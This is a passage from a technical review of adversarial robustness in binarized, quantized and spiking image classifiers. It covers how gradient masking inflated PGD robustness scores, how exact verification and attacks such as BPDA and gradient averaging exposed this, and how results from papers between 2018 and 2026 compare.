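| Gradual rule, α = 1 | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Gradual rule, tuned α | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Tuned α, plus examples from the solver | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

With the usual rule, about half the images that survived PGD still had an adversarial example, compared with about a fifth with the tuned rule. The two networks differ by only 2 points under PGD, but the one with the tuned rule is almost twice as robust.

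Each row is a separately trained network, so the smaller gap could come from a better attack, a network that is easier to attack, or both. Jia and Rinard also compared two rules on the same small network, and replacing the cutoff with the gradual rule raised PGD's success rate from 19.82 to 23.25 percent. So the choice of stand-in affects the attack itself. It mattered little on Gupta and Ajanthan's undefended networks, where adversarial examples were so common that a rough direction was enough to find one.

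PGD can overestimate robustness by much more than this. Jia and Rinard trained a large MNIST network at ε = 0.1 and tested it at 0.3, where its accuracy was 87 percent under PGD but the solver verified 40 percent. PGD can also rank networks wrongly. Of two large CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 2/255, the one trained at 2/255 scored 38 percent under PGD and the one trained at 8/255 scored 32 percent. But the second had slightly higher verifiable accuracy, 31.2 percent against 30.5.

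### Are binarized networks more or less robust?

Jia and Rinard compared their results with published ones for full-precision networks that had the same architectures and were also trained to be robust and easy to verify. The solver used on the full-precision networks sometimes ran out of time, and the last column gives the share of images it left undecided. The binarized networks had no undecided images.

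| Task and bound | Size | Binarized, verified | Full-precision, verified | Full-precision, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 89.29% | 94.33% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 91.68% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 66.42% | 80.68% | 1.02% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 77.59% | 59.6% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 26.13% | 45.93% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 30.49% | 41.4% | 9.6% |
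| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 18.93% | 20.27% | 2.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 22.55% | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The full-precision network did better in six of the eight pairs, and the undecided images could reverse the result in the other two. At 8/255, the best binarized network reached 22.55 percent and the best full-precision network 20.27 percent, though the second figure could be as high as 22.74. At 2/255, the best figures were 30.49 and 45.93 percent, and the undecided images could not close that gap. Jia and Rinard call the verifiable accuracy comparable in most cases, which is fair at 8/255 but overstates how well the binarized networks did at 2/255.

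The MNIST comparison may overstate the binarized networks' robustness. These networks round pixels in steps of 0.61, so a black pixel stays black until it passes 0.305. Rounding therefore erases any change that an attack limited to 0.3 makes to the black background, and this protection doesn't come from binary weights or activations.

PGD also overstated the robustness of the full-precision networks. On MNIST at 0.3, the small full-precision network scored 92 percent under PGD and 81 percent under the solver, with 1 percent undecided. The small binarized network scored 81 and 66 percent. Such a gap is therefore not in itself evidence of an effect specific to binarization. Binarization did clearly speed up verification. For the large CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, verifying an image took 0.18 seconds on average when the network was binarized and 422 seconds when it was full-precision.

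### Verification work since 2020

Recent papers have made the proofs more trustworthy and extended them to other kinds of perturbation, but they study only binarized networks and do not repeat the comparison with full-precision ones.

Jia and Rinard's solver could not produce a proof that another program could check, because the standard proof format does not support counting rules. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running it through the network, but there is no such simple check for a robustness result, so an undetected bug would most likely make networks look safer than they are. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended the format and built a checker that they proved correct. They certified 124 of the 125 queries where the network was robust, compared with 77 for the best earlier method. The checks also exposed a bug in their solver that ordinary testing had missed.

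Exact methods still often run out of time on networks that weren't trained to be easy to verify. In *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) tested an MNIST network with two layers of 500 units, allowing each pixel to change by at most one gray level out of 255. With ten minutes per image, an exact solver verified 50 of 100 digits, showed 15 to be vulnerable and left 35 undecided. Their method computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead, so it can prove robustness but can't find an attack. It verified only 21 digits, but took 11 seconds per image, compared with about 250 for the exact solver, and it also handles limits on Euclidean distance.

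Kim and Luedtke (2025) returned to integer programming in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*. Their method works forward from the pixels and rules out combinations of unit outputs that no permitted perturbation can produce, whereas IProp works backward from the output and can only find attacks. Ruling out these combinations narrows the search enough to verify networks against larger perturbations than earlier integer programs could within the same time limit.

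Two papers reformulate the problem for annealers, machines that search for low-energy states of a quadratic function. Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, found adversarial examples for four networks with seven hidden units each, the best of which classified only 66 percent of black-and-white MNIST digits correctly. They conclude that the method can tell whether a network is robust, but it can only show that a network is not robust, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, claim only to demonstrate non-robustness. They project a 178-fold speedup from a specialized chip.

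Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, show that the difficulty of verification depends on what the attacker may do. If the attacker can cover a rectangle of the image with any pattern, deciding whether some pattern changes the prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes easy if the rectangle must be a single shade. As the shade varies, each first-layer unit flips at most once, so a layer of n units divides the shades into at most n + 1 ranges within which the network's output stays the same. Testing one shade from each range, at every position of the rectangle, gives an exact answer.

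## Other defenses that hid the gradient, from 2018 to 2026

Like the binarized networks, several other defenses presented at the same conference in 2018 looked robust because attackers were following a bad gradient. Researchers have since reported this weakness in spiking networks, other low-precision networks and even ordinary classifiers. The attacks that exposed it also show what a fuller test of the 2018 binarized networks would have included.

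### Seven of nine defenses

Athalye and colleagues surveyed the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The nine include one on detecting adversarial examples, though its authors did not present it as a defense. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* is not among them. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The table gives the accuracy each of the seven kept under the new attack, without any added adversarial training. The perturbation limits differ between datasets.

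| Method | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a row of bits | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Sets random activations to zero | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags unusual inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
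| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the image for a similar generated one | MNIST | 55% |

The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the other kept 15 percent at ε = 0.015.

### Replacing the gradient

Thermometer encoding is the closest of the seven to binarization. It replaces each pixel with a row of bits, one per threshold, and each bit is 1 if the pixel exceeds that threshold. With ten levels, a pixel at 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to stop the network from behaving like a linear function, which was also part of the case for binarized networks as a defense. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work through the encoding because the bits jump from 0 to 1, so the designers wrote their own attack for discrete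 inputs and used it to both train and test the network.

Athalye and colleagues overcame the jumps with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the real network on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the step that has no useful derivative with a smooth function that resembles it. The straight-through estimator is the simplest case. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each bit with a ramp that starts to rise at the bit's threshold. Using the smooth function on both passes worked far less well, presumably because the attacker is then attacking a different network.

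The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding kept 80 percent accuracy at ε = 0.031 in its designers' white-box test. Adversarial examples built on another network lowered that to 67 percent. The transfer attack did more damage than the white-box attack, which is a sign of gradient masking that the plain binarized network had also shown. An attack that used the ramp as the stand-in gradient lowered accuracy to 30 percent, so the transfer result had overstated the network's robustness by at least 37 points. The 39 percent accuracy that the widest plain binarized network kept under transfer attack could also overstate its robustness.

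The encoding also seems to have made the network less robust, since the same kind of adversarial training without it gave 47 percent. Athalye and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak attack used in training, which did not make the network robust to a stronger one.

### Averaging the gradient

Stochastic activation pruning, also from 2018, resembles the S networks, which draw some of their binary weights at random. It sets random activations in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack that added up the gradients from ten random draws at every step. They also fixed a numerical fault, a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9 percent at ε = 0.015 and to 0 percent at ε = 0.031. Even when they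 counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten draws, accuracy at ε = 0.031 stayed below 10 percent.

The same method suits stochastic quantization. The attacker cannot know which weights W the network will draw next, but does know the probabilities, and so looks for an image that raises the average loss over all draws. The gradient of that average is the average of the gradients:

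∇ₓ E[L(W, x, y)] = E[∇ₓL(W, x, y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(Wᵢ, x, y),

where W₁ to W_k are k independent draws. Averaging leaves the part of the gradient that all draws share and shrinks the random part by a factor of √k, so ten draws cut the noise to about a third. The shared part may well be large in the S networks, because only one of their layers is random. Averaging cannot correct the other source of error, the stand-in derivative for the binary activations. A full attack would need to average over draws and also try more than one stand-in, much as Athalye and colleagues combined averaging with a replaced gradient to break image quilting, a defense that rebuilds pictures from random patches.

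Galloway and colleagues could have averaged over draws without computing more gradients, since 100 iterations with ten draws each need as many as the 1,000-iteration attack they ran. That longer attack may have averaged out some of the noise by accident, which would help explain why it nearly halved the narrowest S network's accuracy. They treated the attack's slowness as an advantage of the defense. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument, because a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The designers of random resizing had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, but averaging later cut their defense's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

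Later critics of the S networks did not run the missing test either. Bernhard and colleagues attacked only deterministic networks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) go further in *ARBiBench*, a benchmark of binarized networks, and write that the random approach "has been shown to exhibit fake robustness". They cite the survey by Athalye and colleagues, which contains no test of a binarized network. The criticism is probably right, but the evidence for it is the failure of similar defenses.

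### A defense that passed the checks

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of random weights in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied parametric noise injection, a defense that adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. According to the paper that introduced it, this defense shows none of the five warning signs of masking. Other researchers had begun to treat passing those five checks as proof that a defense was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

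Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without noise in the weights. At ε = 4/255, the plain network kept 51 percent accuracy under PGD, and the noisy networks kept 60 to 63 percent. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy networks fell to between 43 and 48 percent, below the plain network. On a vision transformer, averaging over five draws removed the advantage under PGD. A one-step attack with averaging still left the noisy transformers slightly ahead, so testing requires both averaging and iteration.

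Such a defense could pass the five checks because the noise weakened the gradient without destroying it. More steps and larger bounds would still help the attacker, and a white-box attack could still beat a black-box one, even though every white-box score came out too high. Popovic and colleagues relied on the earlier paper's report that the defense passed and did not repeat the checks on their own networks, which leaves a small gap in the argument. They recommend adding averaged attacks to the checks and note that even this may miss some cases.

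### When adversarial examples do not transfer

The most informative check compares white-box with transfer attacks, but it works only if adversarial examples transfer between networks. Bernhard and colleagues found that they often do not when the networks differ in precision. They suggest this happens because rounding can return an altered activation to its original value, erasing the attack's effect, and because the two networks' gradients may point in different directions. The Carlini-Wagner attack transferred better when allowed larger changes, but not when either network was fully binarized. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a binarized network's gradients are sound.

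A gradient-free attack on the network itself avoids this difficulty. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the fully binarized network of Bernhard and colleagues kept 79 percent accuracy under BIM, the iterative gradient attack, but 40 percent under the gradient-free SPSA at about the same bound. They had found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

The success of a transfer attack also depends on the substitute model. Zhao and colleagues compared seven ways of binarizing a ResNet-18 with the full-precision original. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial examples transferred well between binarized networks but poorly from the full-precision network to the binarized ones. Examples built on another binarized network are therefore a better test for masking in a binarized network.

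They report white-box accuracy under attack as a percentage of accuracy on clean images, which favors less accurate networks compared with the raw figures. On CIFAR-10, with PGD at ε = 0.03, the full-precision network scored 7.9 percent and the binarized ones between 0 and 4.6 percent. On ImageNet, the binarized networks did better at ε = 0.003, scoring between 5.7 and 26.3 percent against the full-precision network's 2.5 percent, but they fell to zero at ε = 0.03.

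Zhao and colleagues link the reversal to the amount of training data and the size of the network. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the full-precision network was more robust than the binarized one when they trained with 6,000 images per class, but less robust with 1,200. The binarized networks also did better on ImageNet under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which avoids the softmax, and under some gradient-free attacks. So their advantage at very small bounds may be partly real.

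Their claim that binarized networks resist black-box attacks better is less convincing. On CIFAR-10, the claim depends mostly on an evolutionary attack that uses only the predicted class. Under that attack, the binarized networks scored about 80 percent and the full-precision network 38 percent. But PGD broke the same binarized networks almost completely at the same bound, so their 80 percent shows how weak the evolutionary attack was.

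### Spiking networks and the choice of stand-in

Each unit in a spiking network sends either a spike or nothing at each time step. Like the sign function in a binarized network, this all-or-nothing output has no useful derivative, so training and attacks both need a stand-in derivative. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) attacked one adversarially trained network with 19 different stand-ins. The network classified 89.5 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table shows its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255.

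| Stand-in derivative used by the attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight-through estimator, derivative set to 1 | 88.8% |
| Same stand-in as in training | 54.8% |
| Best single stand-in | 50.4% |
| All 19, using whichever works on each image | 41.1% |

An attacker who tried only the crude straight-through estimator would have concluded that the network was almost immune. The choice of stand-in changed accuracy by 38 points, far more than in Jia and Rinard's test on a binarized network, and no single stand-in was best for every image. With all 19 stand-ins and a stronger iterative attack, accuracy fell to 21.1 percent. Schmolli and colleagues had converted this network from a non-spiking one, which kept 19.3 percent accuracy under the corresponding attack. At ε = 2/255, the non-spiking network did much better, with 79.5 percent against the spiking network's 62.6 percent.

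Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, describe a different way for an attacker to get the wrong gradient. Some training rules send the error back through fixed random matrices instead of the network's own weights. Networks trained this way looked robust to attacks that used the same random matrices. Lin and Sengupta copied the trained weights into a network with the same structure, backpropagated through those weights with a stand-in for the spikes, and obtained much stronger attacks. They describe this as exploiting transfer between models, but because the copy is identical to the target, the method is closer to replacing the backward pass.

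Reports of natural robustness continue. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) found that a spiking network with no defense kept 40.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. A published network trained to resist attacks had kept 22.7 percent. On clean images, the undefended network was much less accurate, at 73 percent compared with 93 percent for the defended one.

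Luu and Luu acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced the scores, but argue against masking because the size of the gradients stayed stable. This is a poor test, since a gradient of normal size can still point the wrong way. They explain the scores by the many zero entries in the gradient, which hinder the attack, but this is close to a definition of masking. When they replaced a pooling step that blocks most of the gradient with one that lets it through, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell by 7 to 9 points, while clean accuracy rose by about 2. They read this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but giving the attacker a better gradient would have the same effect.

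### Saturation in ordinary networks

Large logits can mask the gradient even in a full-precision network that has no defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that several networks classified nearly every clearly filled or empty bubble correctly, with a confidence that the computer rounded to exactly 1.

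They then ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained on such bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero on every one. For a small convolutional network, it was zero on all 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones, and for a linear classifier it was never zero. Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to the softmax and the limited precision of the arithmetic, and overcame them with a loss based on the difference between logits. Rescaling the logits fixed the same saturation in binarized networks.

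Gupta and Ajanthan had already found masking in binarized networks with no added defense, though the ballot researchers believed that all earlier cases came from attempts to defend a network. The ballot case shows that saturation can occur without binary weights or binary activations. It also shows how much harm a false reading could do. In one worked example, an attacker who controls ballot printing overturns a two-point lead with a success rate of only 10 percent, which researchers would normally report as 90 percent robust accuracy.

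### From two bits to eight

Some researchers still report that low precision protects image classifiers. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) tested networks against 20-step PGD at ε = 0.03. An ordinary full-precision network kept 3 percent accuracy, one quantized after training kept 8 percent, and one trained with quantization kept 53 percent. If coarse values alone protected a network, quantizing after training should have helped more. The attack also seems to have been weak, since it lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained full-precision network only from 78.3 to 74.5 percent.

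Their ImageNet tests used a wider set of attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard suite that contains a gradient-free search. Networks with two or four bits still did better than full-precision ones at small bounds, but their accuracy fell faster as the bound grew. Some of the advantage at small bounds could be real, as with the ImageNet results in ARBiBench, but Guesmi and colleagues attribute it to distorted gradients and numerical instability, which would make it masking. Low precision also offers little protection against an attacker who can make visible changes. Guesmi and colleagues fooled two-bit CIFAR-10 networks more than 70 percent of the time with adversarial patches, small regions of strong and visible change, even when they had built the patches on another network.

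Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about masking at eight bits. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked 8-bit networks of the kind that run on microcontrollers. They trained a substitute model on the target's outputs for 50,000 queries and used it to generate FGSM and PGD examples at ε = 8/255. Transferred to the target, these examples cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3 to 38 percent. The best attack based on querying the target's confidence scores cut accuracy by only 19.7 points, which they attribute to masking. On full-precision networks, the transfer attack was weaker than the score-based attack.

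Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found no sign of masking in 8-bit networks that decode imagined movements from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their networks used simulated 8-bit rounding that lets gradients through. The 8-bit versions of one network kept 22.5 to 22.6 percent accuracy under direct PGD attack and 22.7 to 22.8 percent on adversarial examples built on their full-precision counterpart. The full-precision network kept 22.8 percent under direct attack. The gradients of the 8-bit and full-precision networks were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. This is good evidence that the rounding added no masking, although a fault shared by both versions would also have produced matching scores. Rehman and Shafique limit their conclusion to one dataset, two network designs and gradient-based attacks.

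The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks. Huckelberry and colleagues showed that query-based attacks on an 8-bit network can do badly, but they did not try backpropagating through the network with a stand-in derivative. Rehman and Shafique did, and their attack worked. Bernhard and colleagues had already found the same difference on a two-bit network, where the query-based ZOO attack did worse than BIM.
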